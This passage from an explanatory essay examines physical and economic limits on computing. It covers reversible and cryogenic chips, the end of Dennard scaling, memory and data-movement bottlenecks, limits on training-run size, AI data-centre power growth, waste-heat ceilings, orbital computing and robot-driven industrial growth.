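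A 29% saving means 1.41 times as many operations per joule, which AI chips gain in about a year of ordinary progress. The chip used a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, which is more than a decade old. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had concentrated on the resonator and kept the logic simple, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and size. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's early chips as proof of concept.

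Vaire says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. Ice River is weak evidence for this. It shows that a chip made in an ordinary factory can recover energy while computing at a useful speed. But an AI chip has billions of transistors and long wires, and the energy saving might disappear at that scale.

### Computing in the cold

Since the Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, a colder computer can erase more bits per joule. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the limit is about a quarter of its value at room temperature. At 4 kelvin, it is 75 times lower than at room temperature.

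On Earth, a refrigerator uses up the whole gain. Moving one joule of heat from a cold chip at temperature T<sub>c</sub> to a room at temperature T<sub>h</sub> takes at least T<sub>h</sub>/T<sub>c</sub> − 1 joules of work. An erasure in the chip releases kT<sub>c</sub> ln 2, so the total energy, including refrigeration, is at least

kT<sub>c</sub> ln 2 × T<sub>h</sub>/T<sub>c</sub> = kT<sub>h</sub> ln 2.

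This is exactly the limit at room temperature, and real refrigerators need several times the ideal amount of work.

Cooling can still help chips that are far above the limit, because transistors leak less and wires conduct better in the cold. With a perfect refrigerator, a chip at 77 kelvin saves energy overall if it uses less than about a quarter of what it would use at room temperature. At 4 kelvin, it would have to use less than a 75th. Cooling also helps a reversible computer by making thermal errors much rarer. Halving the temperature changes an error rate of one in 10<sup>20</sup> into one in 10<sup>40</sup>, if the energy barrier stays the same.

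A computer in deep space needs no refrigerator, because it can radiate heat into surroundings at about 3 kelvin. The limit there is 100 times lower than at room temperature, which is equivalent to almost seven doublings of energy efficiency. But cold objects radiate very slowly: a surface at 300 kelvin gives off about 460 watts per square metre, while one at 30 kelvin gives off a ten-thousandth of that. A one-kilowatt computer at 30 kelvin would need a radiator of about 22,000 square metres, or three football pitches, to reduce the minimum energy per erasure tenfold. For a given radiator area, a computer at 30 kelvin does a thousand times fewer erasures per second than one at 300 kelvin.

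The universe is also still cooling. In 2017 Sandberg and two colleagues argued that a civilisation could do about 10<sup>30</sup> times as much computing with the same energy if it waited until space was far colder. Bennett and two other researchers replied that waiting isn't necessary, because a computer can transfer its unwanted entropy to any matter that isn't completely disordered, which the universe already has plenty of.

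## What holds back the speed of real chips?

Heat stopped chipmakers from raising clock rates around 2004. Since then, designers have greatly increased throughput by putting more circuits on each chip and running them in parallel, but serial speed has improved far less. By one estimate, the energy efficiency of standard chips could still rise about 200-fold, which is much less than the Landauer limit would allow. Moving data to the circuits is now often a bigger problem than doing arithmetic on it.

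### Why clock rates stopped rising

A chip's clock sends out regular pulses, and its circuits do one small step of work per pulse. The clock rate, the number of pulses per second, therefore largely determines serial speed. The computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes recalled in *The CMOS End-Point and Related Topics in Computing*, a paper from about 1995, that a leading microprocessor of 1986 ran at 8 megahertz. By 2004 Intel was developing one that would run at 4 gigahertz, 500 times as fast, or about nine doublings in 18 years.

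Most of this came from shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that do a chip's work. In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues worked out what happens if every dimension of a transistor shrinks by the same factor as its voltage. A transistor that keeps switching uses a power of roughly

P = CV<sup>2</sup>f,

where V is the voltage, f is how often the transistor switches, and C is its capacitance, the charge it takes to raise the voltage by one volt. Suppose everything shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, as it typically did from one generation of chips to the next:

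1. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
2. Its capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of what they were.
3. It switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast.
4. Its power becomes 0.7 × 0.7<sup>2</sup> × 1.4, or about half.
5. Twice as many transistors at half the power each produce the same heat as before.

This is Dennard scaling. For about thirty years it gave engineers twice as many transistors per generation, each 40% faster, without extra heat.

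Dennard scaling depended on lowering the supply voltage, and leakage stopped that. A transistor turns on when the voltage at its gate, the part that controls it, passes a threshold. If the supply voltage is lowered, the threshold must be lowered too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely. At room temperature, the current that leaks through it rises at least tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the threshold, so a reduction of 0.1 volts multiplies leakage by at least 46. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that leakage power was 0.01% of switching power when chip features were 1 micrometre wide, and about 10% when they were 0.1 micrometres wide.

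Chipmakers therefore almost stopped lowering the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, each transistor uses as much power as before, and twice as many in the same area produce twice the heat. Intel cancelled its 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because cooling it would have been too awkward (Markov 2014, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*). Other manufacturers kept clock speeds between 1 and 6 gigahertz. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, runs at 1.83 gigahertz, less than half the speed Intel had planned 18 years earlier.

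Transistors kept getting smaller and more numerous. In an interview that HPCwire quoted, Tom Conte, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, said of the years after 2005, "we've been getting more transistors but they're really not all that much better."

Designers used the extra transistors to build several processors, or cores, on one chip. A core that runs 20% slower can also use about 20% less voltage, so its power falls to 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 51%, of its full-speed level. Two such cores use about as much power as one core at full speed and do 1.6 times as much work, provided the work splits evenly between them.

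### Amdahl's law

Some work doesn't split. Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, says how much this matters. If a fraction s of a job has to run one step after another, N processors can speed up the whole job by at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours cannot be split.

| Processors | Hours | Speedup |
| --- | --- | --- |
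| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.10 | 19.6 |
| 1 million | 5.00 | 20.0 |

The first ten processors save 85 hours, and the last 999,000 save about six minutes. A single processor with ten times the serial speed would finish in 10 hours, faster than ten ordinary processors.

In 1988 John Gustafson pointed out that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If a thousand processors wait 5 hours for the serial part and then work for 95 hours, they do 95,000 hours of parallel work, while a single processor would do 95 in the same time. Training AI is this kind of job, because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Wilkes had warned that most programs would need great effort to run even two or three times faster on a parallel machine. He was right about ordinary software, but AI became the most important use of fast chips and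 happened to suit parallel ones.

The finite speed of signals also limits work that splits well among processors. In three-dimensional space, a processor can receive signals from at most about t<sup>3</sup> others in t steps. Each of those has done at most t steps, so the result can draw on no more than about t<sup>4</sup> steps of work. A computation that needs a trillion steps in total therefore takes at least about 1,000 steps one after another, or 10,000 on a flat chip, however many processors share it. Markov, who takes this result from a 1988 paper by Fisher, considers it one of the few general limits tight enough to matter in practice.

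### Size, voltage and heat

More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* explains that as a flat transistor shrinks, its two ends get so close that electrons leak between them even when it is off. Electrons also escape through the insulation under the gate by tunnelling, which means passing through a barrier they don't have the energy to climb over. Tunnelling becomes far more likely as the barrier gets thinner. By the early 2010s the insulation was only a few atoms thick, so a few missing atoms could change how a transistor behaved.

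Chipmakers got round this by changing the transistor's shape. In the 2010s they stood the channel that carries the current on edge, like a fin, and wrapped the gate around three sides of it. The newest transistors have a gate on all four sides. According to figures in Ho and colleagues' paper, if every transistor on the H100 leaked as much as some older designs, leakage alone would use 520 of the chip's 700 watts. With a low-leakage fin transistor, it would use about a hundredth of a watt.

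Voltage is harder to lower. Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut it by a factor of twelve. In theory a transistor can work at 36 millivolts, but its current when on is then only four times its current when off. One analysis found that circuits use the least energy at about 0.2 volts, because below that they become so slow that leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Another put the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 needed to limit leakage and 0.3 to deliver enough current. Lowering the voltage can save a lot of energy if the designer accepts much slower circuits, so it again favours throughput over serial speed.

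The heat also has to leave the chip. An H100 produces 700 watts on about 8 square centimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre, more than ten times the heat per area of a kitchen hotplate. To limit the heat, designers can leave part of a chip switched off, called dark silicon, or run all of it more slowly. Stacking circuits in layers makes the problem worse, because each layer adds heat but the surface it escapes through stays the same size.

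### Wires and memory

Light travels 16 centimetres during one cycle of the H100's clock. It would travel 10 centimetres per cycle at 3 gigahertz, 6 centimetres at 5 gigahertz, and 3 centimetres at 10 gigahertz, which is about the width of an H100. If clock rates had kept doubling every two years after 2004, they would now be around 8 terahertz, and light would travel 0.04 millimetres per cycle.

Signals on a chip are much slower than light, because a transistor has to charge the whole wire before the other end responds. The delay is proportional to the wire's resistance times its capacitance. If a short wire shrinks to 0.7 of its size in every direction, its resistance rises by a factor of 1.4 and its capacitance falls by the same factor, so the delay stays the same while the transistors around it get faster. A wire that crosses the entire chip can't get shorter, so shrinking its width and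 thickness to 0.7 doubles both its resistance and its delay.

Wires replaced transistors as the main cause of delay in chips in about 2000. Designers place small amplifiers called repeaters along long wires to speed up the signals. Repeaters do no computing, but Markov reported that they made up 50% to 80% of the logic gates in high-performance chips of 2014.

Fetching data from memory takes longer still. The H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> multiplications and as many additions per second on one-byte numbers, but its main memory delivers only 3.35 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second. To stay busy, the chip has to do about 300 multiplications for every byte it moves. Multiplying two square tables with n rows takes n<sup>3</sup> multiplications and moves 3n<sup>2</sup> bytes, or n/3 multiplications per byte. If the tables have fewer than about 900 rows, the arithmetic circuits spend part of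 their time waiting for data.

Moving data also uses more energy than computing with it. In Ho and colleagues' survey, an operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and reading one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about as much energy as 500 operations. AI chips are efficient only because they use each number many times before fetching the next.

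### How efficient can standard chips become?

Nearly all chips use CMOS, which builds logic from complementary pairs of transistors, one of which is off when the other is on. Ho and colleagues estimated the highest energy efficiency this technology can reach. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V<sup>2</sup>)

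They gave each quantity a range and repeatedly drew random values from it. For four-bit arithmetic, they assumed 30 to 3,000 switches, as many wires, wire lengths of 12.5 to 190 nanometres, and 0.1 to 0.6 volts. At mid-range values, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> joules per operation. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit arithmetic, this is 207 times the efficiency of the H100.

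The estimate covers digital chips that run near room temperature, store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and turn their switching energy into heat. Reversible chips could exceed it. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of five in either direction (one standard deviation).

Nvidia's figures for a whole site of Rubin chips imply about 1.7 × 10<sup>12</sup> 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> for the H100. The real improvement is larger, because the H100's figure leaves out the energy used by cooling and everything else at the site. On these numbers, Rubin's efficiency is still about 170 times below the ceiling. If efficiency keeps rising by 40% a year, chips would reach the ceiling in about 15 years, or in 10 to 20 years if the estimate is off by up to one standard deviation.

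Even that may be optimistic, because the middle of the ranges depends on improvements that the industry hasn't planned. The capacitance of a metre of wire has not fallen since at least 2007, and an industry roadmap from 2022 projected that it would be the same in 2037. The roadmap also projected a voltage of 0.6 volts and transistor gates 38 nanometres apart, which implies wires about 190 nanometres long. With 300 wires per operation, those values give only about ten times Rubin's efficiency, which would take seven years to reach at the recent rate.

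### How large can a training run be?

An AI company can get past the limits of one chip by using hundreds of thousands, but the chips have to exchange data. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how large a training run can get before this exchange slows it down.

Training is serial in two ways. The system processes a batch of text, adjusts the model's parameters, and only then starts on the next batch. Within each batch, the data has to pass through the model's layers in order. This leads to a maximum size:

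1. A model with N parameters needs about 20N tokens (short pieces of text) for efficient training.
2. If each batch contains B tokens, training takes 20N/B steps.
3. Each step passes through L layers forwards and then backwards, with two multiplications of large tables per layer each way, or 4L in total.
4. Each multiplication takes at least a time t, because chips need time to start work and exchange results.
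5. The run therefore takes at least 80NLt/B, however many chips it uses.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works this out for batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers, a delay of 9 microseconds and a three-month run. The largest possible model has about 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP to train. The run would take nearly two billion steps of about four milliseconds each.

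Efficiency falls much earlier. As the work spreads over more chips, each chip gets smaller tables of numbers to multiply and spends more of its time moving data. Above about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, the chips fall below 80% of the efficiency that one chip can sustain alone, the cutoff Erdil and Schneider-Joseph chose. They simulated several ways to keep efficiency above that cutoff in larger computations.

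| Change | Efficient up to about (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| None (H100 chips in groups of eight) | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Both | 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Same hardware, much larger batches | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> |

Shorter delays or faster links alone help by a factor of 5 to 20, but together they help by a factor of 2,500. Larger batches would help even more, because they mean fewer steps. But a batch only has to be large enough to show which way the parameters should change, and extra text beyond that is mostly wasted. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the useful batch size grows with the sixth root of the computing used. The last row instead uses the Chinese company DeepSeek's finding that it grows with roughly the cube root, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider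 rather optimistic. Epoch AI discusses a third estimate of the threshold, about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup>.

The ceiling therefore depends more on a poorly understood fact about training than on the hardware. It also grows with the square of the time allowed, so a one-year run could be 16 times as large as a three-month run. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, but runs of more than a year are unlikely.

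When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote their paper, the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI puts the later run for xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and says the computing used in frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that a site in Abilene, Texas, will have enough chips in 2026 for a run of 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. One more year of fivefold growth would bring runs to the size at which efficiency starts to fall on H100s.

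The newer hardware should raise that threshold. The Abilene site uses Nvidia's fastest links to connect its chips in groups of 72 instead of eight. But Epoch AI found that delay had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware measure, and unless delays shorten, the benefit of faster links is limited.

### Limits that gave way and limits that held

Engineers have often predicted the end of progress in chips too early. Chipmakers print circuits with light, which can't focus on a spot much smaller than its wavelength. With the 193-nanometre light that factories used for many years, the smallest feature should have been about 69 nanometres wide. Markov describes how factories used the same light for the 45-nanometre to 22-nanometre generations and then for the 14-nanometre generation. They distorted the pattern on purpose, so that blurring turned it into the right shape,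 and printed fine patterns in several passes. Factories now also use 13.5-nanometre light.

Around 1995, Wilkes reported general agreement that CMOS would stop improving when features reached 100 or perhaps 50 nanometres. A "1" would then consist of hundreds of electrons instead of thousands, and random variation in their number would cause trouble. Chipmakers have since made features much smaller than that. Forecasters in the early 2000s expected leakage to use most of a processor's power by the end of the decade, but fin transistors helped prevent that.

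Optimistic forecasts failed as well. The industry once agreed that 45-nanometre chips would run at 10 gigahertz, but they ran at 3 or 4. Wilkes was right about clock rates, though he was wrong about the cause and wrong that CMOS would stop at his end-point. He wrote that beyond it there would "certainly be no more routine doubling of speed every two years", and Intel gave up on 4 gigahertz when its newest chips had features of about 90 nanometres.

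Markov concludes that engineers can get past a limit by understanding its assumptions. The optical limit depended on the mask's pattern having to look like the circuit, and the leakage forecasts depended on transistors being flat. Engineers could change both. The voltage limit, which has held for twenty years, comes from the random thermal motion of electrons, and that motion is the same in a conventional transistor of any shape. Markov also thinks that limits like Lloyd's are too loose to affect practical computers.

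### The roadmap to 2041

Imec, a Belgian research institute that works with all the large chipmakers, published a roadmap in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* lists the sizes the roadmap projects. Names such as "2 nanometres" no longer describe anything physical on the chip, so actual size is measured by the distance between neighbouring gates and the height of a standard cell, the basic block from which designers assemble logic. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of area, which is used to calculate the last column of the table.

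| Generation | Year | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density compared with 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 nm | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| 1.4 nm | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| 1 nm | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 nm | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 nm | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 nm | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

Density roughly triples in 12 years, doubling about every seven years. Under Moore's law it would have risen 64-fold in that time. Stacking whole layers of logic could increase density further, if engineers can cool them. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in size, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl" despite enormous research efforts.

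From about 2033, most of the planned gain in density depends on CFETs, which stack the two transistors of each CMOS pair instead of placing them side by side. Imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* (September 2026) reports that the share of working lower transistors on its test devices had risen from 45% to 85%. A commercial chip has tens of billions of transistors and needs almost all of them to work, so CFETs are still far from production.

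The largest planned gains are in moving data. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) follows the roadmap to 2041 and describes the silicon base that connects a processor to its memory. The bandwidth of fast memory built into this base should rise 200-fold between the 1.4-nanometre generation and 2041, from 0.01 to 2 terabytes per second per square millimetre. If that succeeds, chips will make fuller use of the arithmetic circuits they already have.

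### Chips that AI helps design

Software has laid out most of the wiring on chips since the 1980s, and better software makes better chips. Markov mentions an optimisation method that cut the power use of some Intel chips by 30% without AI, about the same saving as Vaire's reversible test chip.

The measured gains from AI have so far been of similar size or smaller. Nvidia trained a system by trial and error to design adders, and its best design was 25% smaller than an equally fast one from standard software. The H100's generation of chips contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed by this system. But adders take up little of a chip. If they occupied 2% of it, making them 25% smaller would save only 0.5% of the chip's area, by the same reasoning as Amdahl's law.

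Google reported in 2021 that its AI could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. The company has used the method for its own AI chips. Critics, including Markov, later argued that conventional software does the job as well or better, and Google disputed their tests. This dispute makes the case weak evidence that AI improves the finished chip, but saving engineers weeks of work would still shorten the design cycle.

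A much better designer could improve more than a chip's adders. Ho and colleagues calculated that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves such operations, that third has about ten times as many transistors as the arithmetic requires. Much of the excess does necessary work, such as storing data and controlling the order of operations. A designer that somehow eliminated all of it would make a one-time gain of a factor of ten, or a little over three doublings.

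## How much computing could be built and powered?

Even if the speed of each chip is limited, people can add computing power by making more chips. The world's stock of AI computing more than triples every year, but shortages of electricity, memory and money will probably slow that growth before 2030. The outer limits are much higher. AI could use about 67,000 times as much power as it did in 2025 before its heat alone warmed the Earth by 1.2°C, and computers in space could use far more.

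### The stock of AI computing

Epoch AI measures AI computing in H100-equivalents, so a chip that does 2.3 times as many eight-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world's stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, or about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> eight-bit operations per second. The stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*).

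These are estimates based on company revenues, media reports and analysts' figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that most of them could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and that they include chips not yet switched on. But at this rate, a factor of 1.5 is only four months of growth.

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have disclosed how much power its computing uses over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. OpenAI's power use tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025.

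The International Energy Agency (IEA) measures electricity consumption instead. Its report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* says that data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, and projects 950 terawatt-hours for 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, expects AI data centres to triple their use over those five years and conventional ones to use 40% more. These figures imply that AI data centres used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 19 gigawatts on average. That fits the 30 gigawatts fairly well, because data centres typically draw only 60% to 80% of their capacity, as Epoch AI notes, and some of the chips were not yet running.

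Most of the growth in computing capacity comes from using more power. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months. Capacity therefore grows about 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from more efficient chips and matches the 40% annual improvement in AI hardware.

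The largest site in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which was due to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody builds a bigger site first, the capacity of the largest site will have doubled only every ten months over that period. But companies can turn empty land into a working data centre in less than two years, so plans from mid-2026 may leave out the largest site of 2028.

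### What could slow growth before 2030?

If the power capacity of AI data centres doubled every year from 30 gigawatts, it would reach 960 gigawatts at the end of 2030. Even if they drew only 70% of that capacity, they would use about a fifth of the world's electricity.

Forecasts are well below that. The IEA's projection implies an average of about 58 gigawatts for AI data centres in 2030, or one doubling every 3.2 years. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue. The research organisation RAND projects up to 327 gigawatts worldwide, as cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

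The IEA's figure is low partly because the agency expects equipment shortages. Kauf lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, and measures the delays in years. The IEA reports that gas turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, and turbines are now in short supply.

Many American developers plan to avoid the wait for the grid by generating electricity on site. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of such gas projects, but the IEA found that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power worldwide by 2030. A data centre that relies on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to keep running through breakdowns and sudden changes in demand.

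Ostrovsky points out that American data centres could free up 76 gigawatts of existing grid capacity by partly shutting down at times of peak demand, which would cut their annual consumption by 0.25%. Electricity also costs much less than the chips it runs, so AI companies can outbid most other customers. I would be surprised if a shortage of electricity stopped the growth altogether, but it can easily make each doubling take longer.

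Chips may be harder to get. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Expanding the supply of processors takes longer, because a new chip factory takes years to build and equip. The most advanced factories need lithography machines that print with 13.5-nanometre light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and it sold 44 in 2024. AI companies can get more chips from existing factories by outbidding phone makers, but once AI chips use most of that capacity, further growth depends on new factories and machines.

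Money also limits how much computing can be built. The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and the IEA expects 75% more in 2026. If investment kept growing at that rate, it would reach about $6.6 trillion in 2030, a fifth of what the American economy now produces in a year. According to Epoch AI, the capital spending of five large companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would leave them more dependent on borrowing. But Epoch AI also concluded from a study of Anthropic that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Investors may well pay for the next doubling, but they can't pay for five more at this pace unless AI earns enormous revenues.

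### From the power grid to the Sun

None of these shortages is permanent, because people can build more turbines and factories. The permanent limits depend on how much energy is available. The table shows how many times AI's power use could double from its 2025 level of 30 gigawatts before reaching several much larger amounts.

| Power supply | Watts | Doublings from 2025 | Years at one doubling a year | Years at the IEA's pace |
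| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the energy people use today | 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 9 | 9 | 30 |
| Solar panels on all the world's land | 7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 18 | 18 | 56 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 22 | 22 | 71 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 53 | 53 | 169 |

The second row assumes that panels turn 20% of the sunlight into electricity and leaves no land for farms or forests. The last column extends the IEA's projected doubling time for AI of 3.2 years beyond 2030, although the agency makes no such forecast for later decades. Even at that pace, AI would need the Sun's entire output before 2200. The current growth of AI hardware must therefore be temporary, but it could continue for a long time by the standards of the technology industry.

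### Why heat matters before fuel runs out

On Earth, waste heat becomes a problem long before fuel does. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, whether it runs a computer or a car, and the planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. A simple calculation shows how much that would warm the surface:

1. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and radiates about the same amount.
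2. If people release another P terawatts from a source such as nuclear fusion, the Earth has to radiate 122,000 + P.
3. The power that a warm object radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature.
4. The average surface temperature, now about 288 kelvin, therefore rises to 288 × (1 + P/122,000)<sup>1/4</sup>.

People now use about 20 terawatts, which by this formula warms the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The warming from greenhouse gases is separate and far larger. Using 100 times as much energy would add 1.2°C, 1,000 times as much 11°C, and 10,000 times as much 79°C. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, or tenfold per century, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years.

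The oceans contain roughly 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> kilograms of deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion reactors could use as fuel. If such reactors worked well, this would supply 100 times today's energy use for more than 200 million years. The warming of 1.2°C would arrive much sooner, within decades or centuries of reaching that level of energy use.

The calculation assumes that clouds, ice and greenhouse gases stay as they are, but warming melts ice and adds water vapour to the air, which would probably cause further warming. It also assumes that the energy doesn't come from sunlight. Solar panels mostly use energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. Solar power can avoid much of the waste heat, but it can't supply more energy than arrives as sunlight.

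If the world accepted 1.2°C of extra warming from energy use and gave almost all of that energy to AI, AI would have 2,000 terawatts, 16 doublings above its power use in 2025. Standard chips would add seven more doublings if they reached their efficiency ceiling, about 170 times the efficiency of Nvidia's Rubin. Together, these gains would allow about 11 million times as much computing. Hawkins's ceiling on the size of computers therefore exists but is at least 23 doublings away, even for conventional chips on one planet.

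### Computing in orbit

A computer in orbit can send its heat straight into space, and in a suitable orbit its solar panels are in sunlight almost all the time. A panel there collects several times as much energy per year as the same panel on the ground.

A data centre in space has no air or water to carry its heat away, but it can radiate the heat if its radiator is large enough. At 300 kelvin, an ideal radiator with two exposed sides gives off about 920 watts per square metre. Ignoring heat absorbed from the Sun and the Earth, a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.1 square kilometres of radiator at that temperature, or about 0.6 square kilometres at 350 kelvin. Powering it would take 2.9 square kilometres of solar panels with 25% efficiency, so the radiators would be smaller than the panels.

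Weight is a bigger difficulty. If the panels, radiators and computers together weighed 10 kilograms per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 10,000 tonnes. All rockets combined now carry only a few thousand tonnes into orbit each year. Technicians also can't easily replace a broken chip in space. Satellites that train a model together have to fly close to one another and exchange data quickly.

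The first computing hardware launched for orbital data centres has been tiny. The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 in November 2025, when the stock on the ground was well over ten million H100-equivalents. Google announced plans that month to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, but the request is weak evidence of when anyone could build them.

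In the long run, computing in orbit matters because it avoids the limit set by waste heat on Earth. The next limit would be the Sun's output. A shell around the Sun at the Earth's distance could collect all of it, but even at one kilogram per square metre the shell would have a mass of 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> kilograms, nearly as much as Mercury. Collectors closer to the Sun would need less material but would get hotter. Today's industry could not build anything on this scale, so how much could be built depends on how fast industry could grow.

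### Robots that build robots

Some researchers expect an "industrial explosion" to follow an intelligence explosion. The argument goes like this:

1. Industry grows slowly today partly because factories need human workers, whose number hardly grows.
2. Advanced AI could control robots that do all the physical work, including mining, construction and making more robots.
3. The number of robots and factories would then grow in proportion to how many there already were, which is exponential growth.
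4. Experience would make robots cheaper and quicker to build, so each doubling would take less time than the last.

Until robots are good enough at physical work, AI could direct human workers. Proponents of this idea guess that better-instructed workers, better-run companies and people moving from office jobs into manual ones could together raise physical output about tenfold. This would be a one-time gain, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

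One estimate is that the first doublings by robots would take about a year each. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If they had made only buildings and equipment, they could have produced as much as they already had in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this time, while the cost of raw materials and other inputs would lengthen it.

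How quickly the doublings then speed up depends on learning. In most industries, production has to double several times before costs halve. The proponents estimate that the number of robots would have to double one to five times for its growth rate to double. If three doublings are needed, each one takes 79% as long as the last, nearly the same as the accelerating machine's 80%.

They also suggest that doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that such comparisons are weak evidence. The animals show that physical things can multiply that fast, but not that AI could build machines that do, because a fruit fly doesn't contain computer chips or steel bearings and its food grows by itself.

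Epoch AI objects more broadly that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how difficult particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long development would take. The only public example it could find is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which could double within weeks in an economy with plenty of robot labour. This is better evidence than fruit flies, but it covers only energy, and robots and data centres also need chips.

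A modern chip spends roughly three months in the factory, going through hundreds of steps, and the factory itself takes years to build. Thinking faster doesn't make a chemical reaction or a reliability test finish sooner. Much of the present delay could disappear, since part of the wait for a gas turbine is a queue behind other orders, and xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. But if robots need chips, and chipmaking capacity takes at least six months to double, the number of working robots can't keep doubling faster than that for long.

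The table shows how much this matters. It assumes that the number of robots grows from about 100,000 to 10<sup>14</sup>, which takes 30 doublings, and that the first doubling takes a year. The proponents chose 10<sup>14</sup> because that many robots, using 100 watts each, would need about 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is more electricity than solar panels covering all the world's land would produce, so 10<sup>14</sup> is somewhat too high, but correcting it would remove less than one doubling.

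| Doublings of robots needed to double their growth rate | Total time if doublings can shrink to a week | Total time if they can't go below six months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 3 | 5.0 years | 15.9 years |
| 5 | 7.6 years | 16.4 years |
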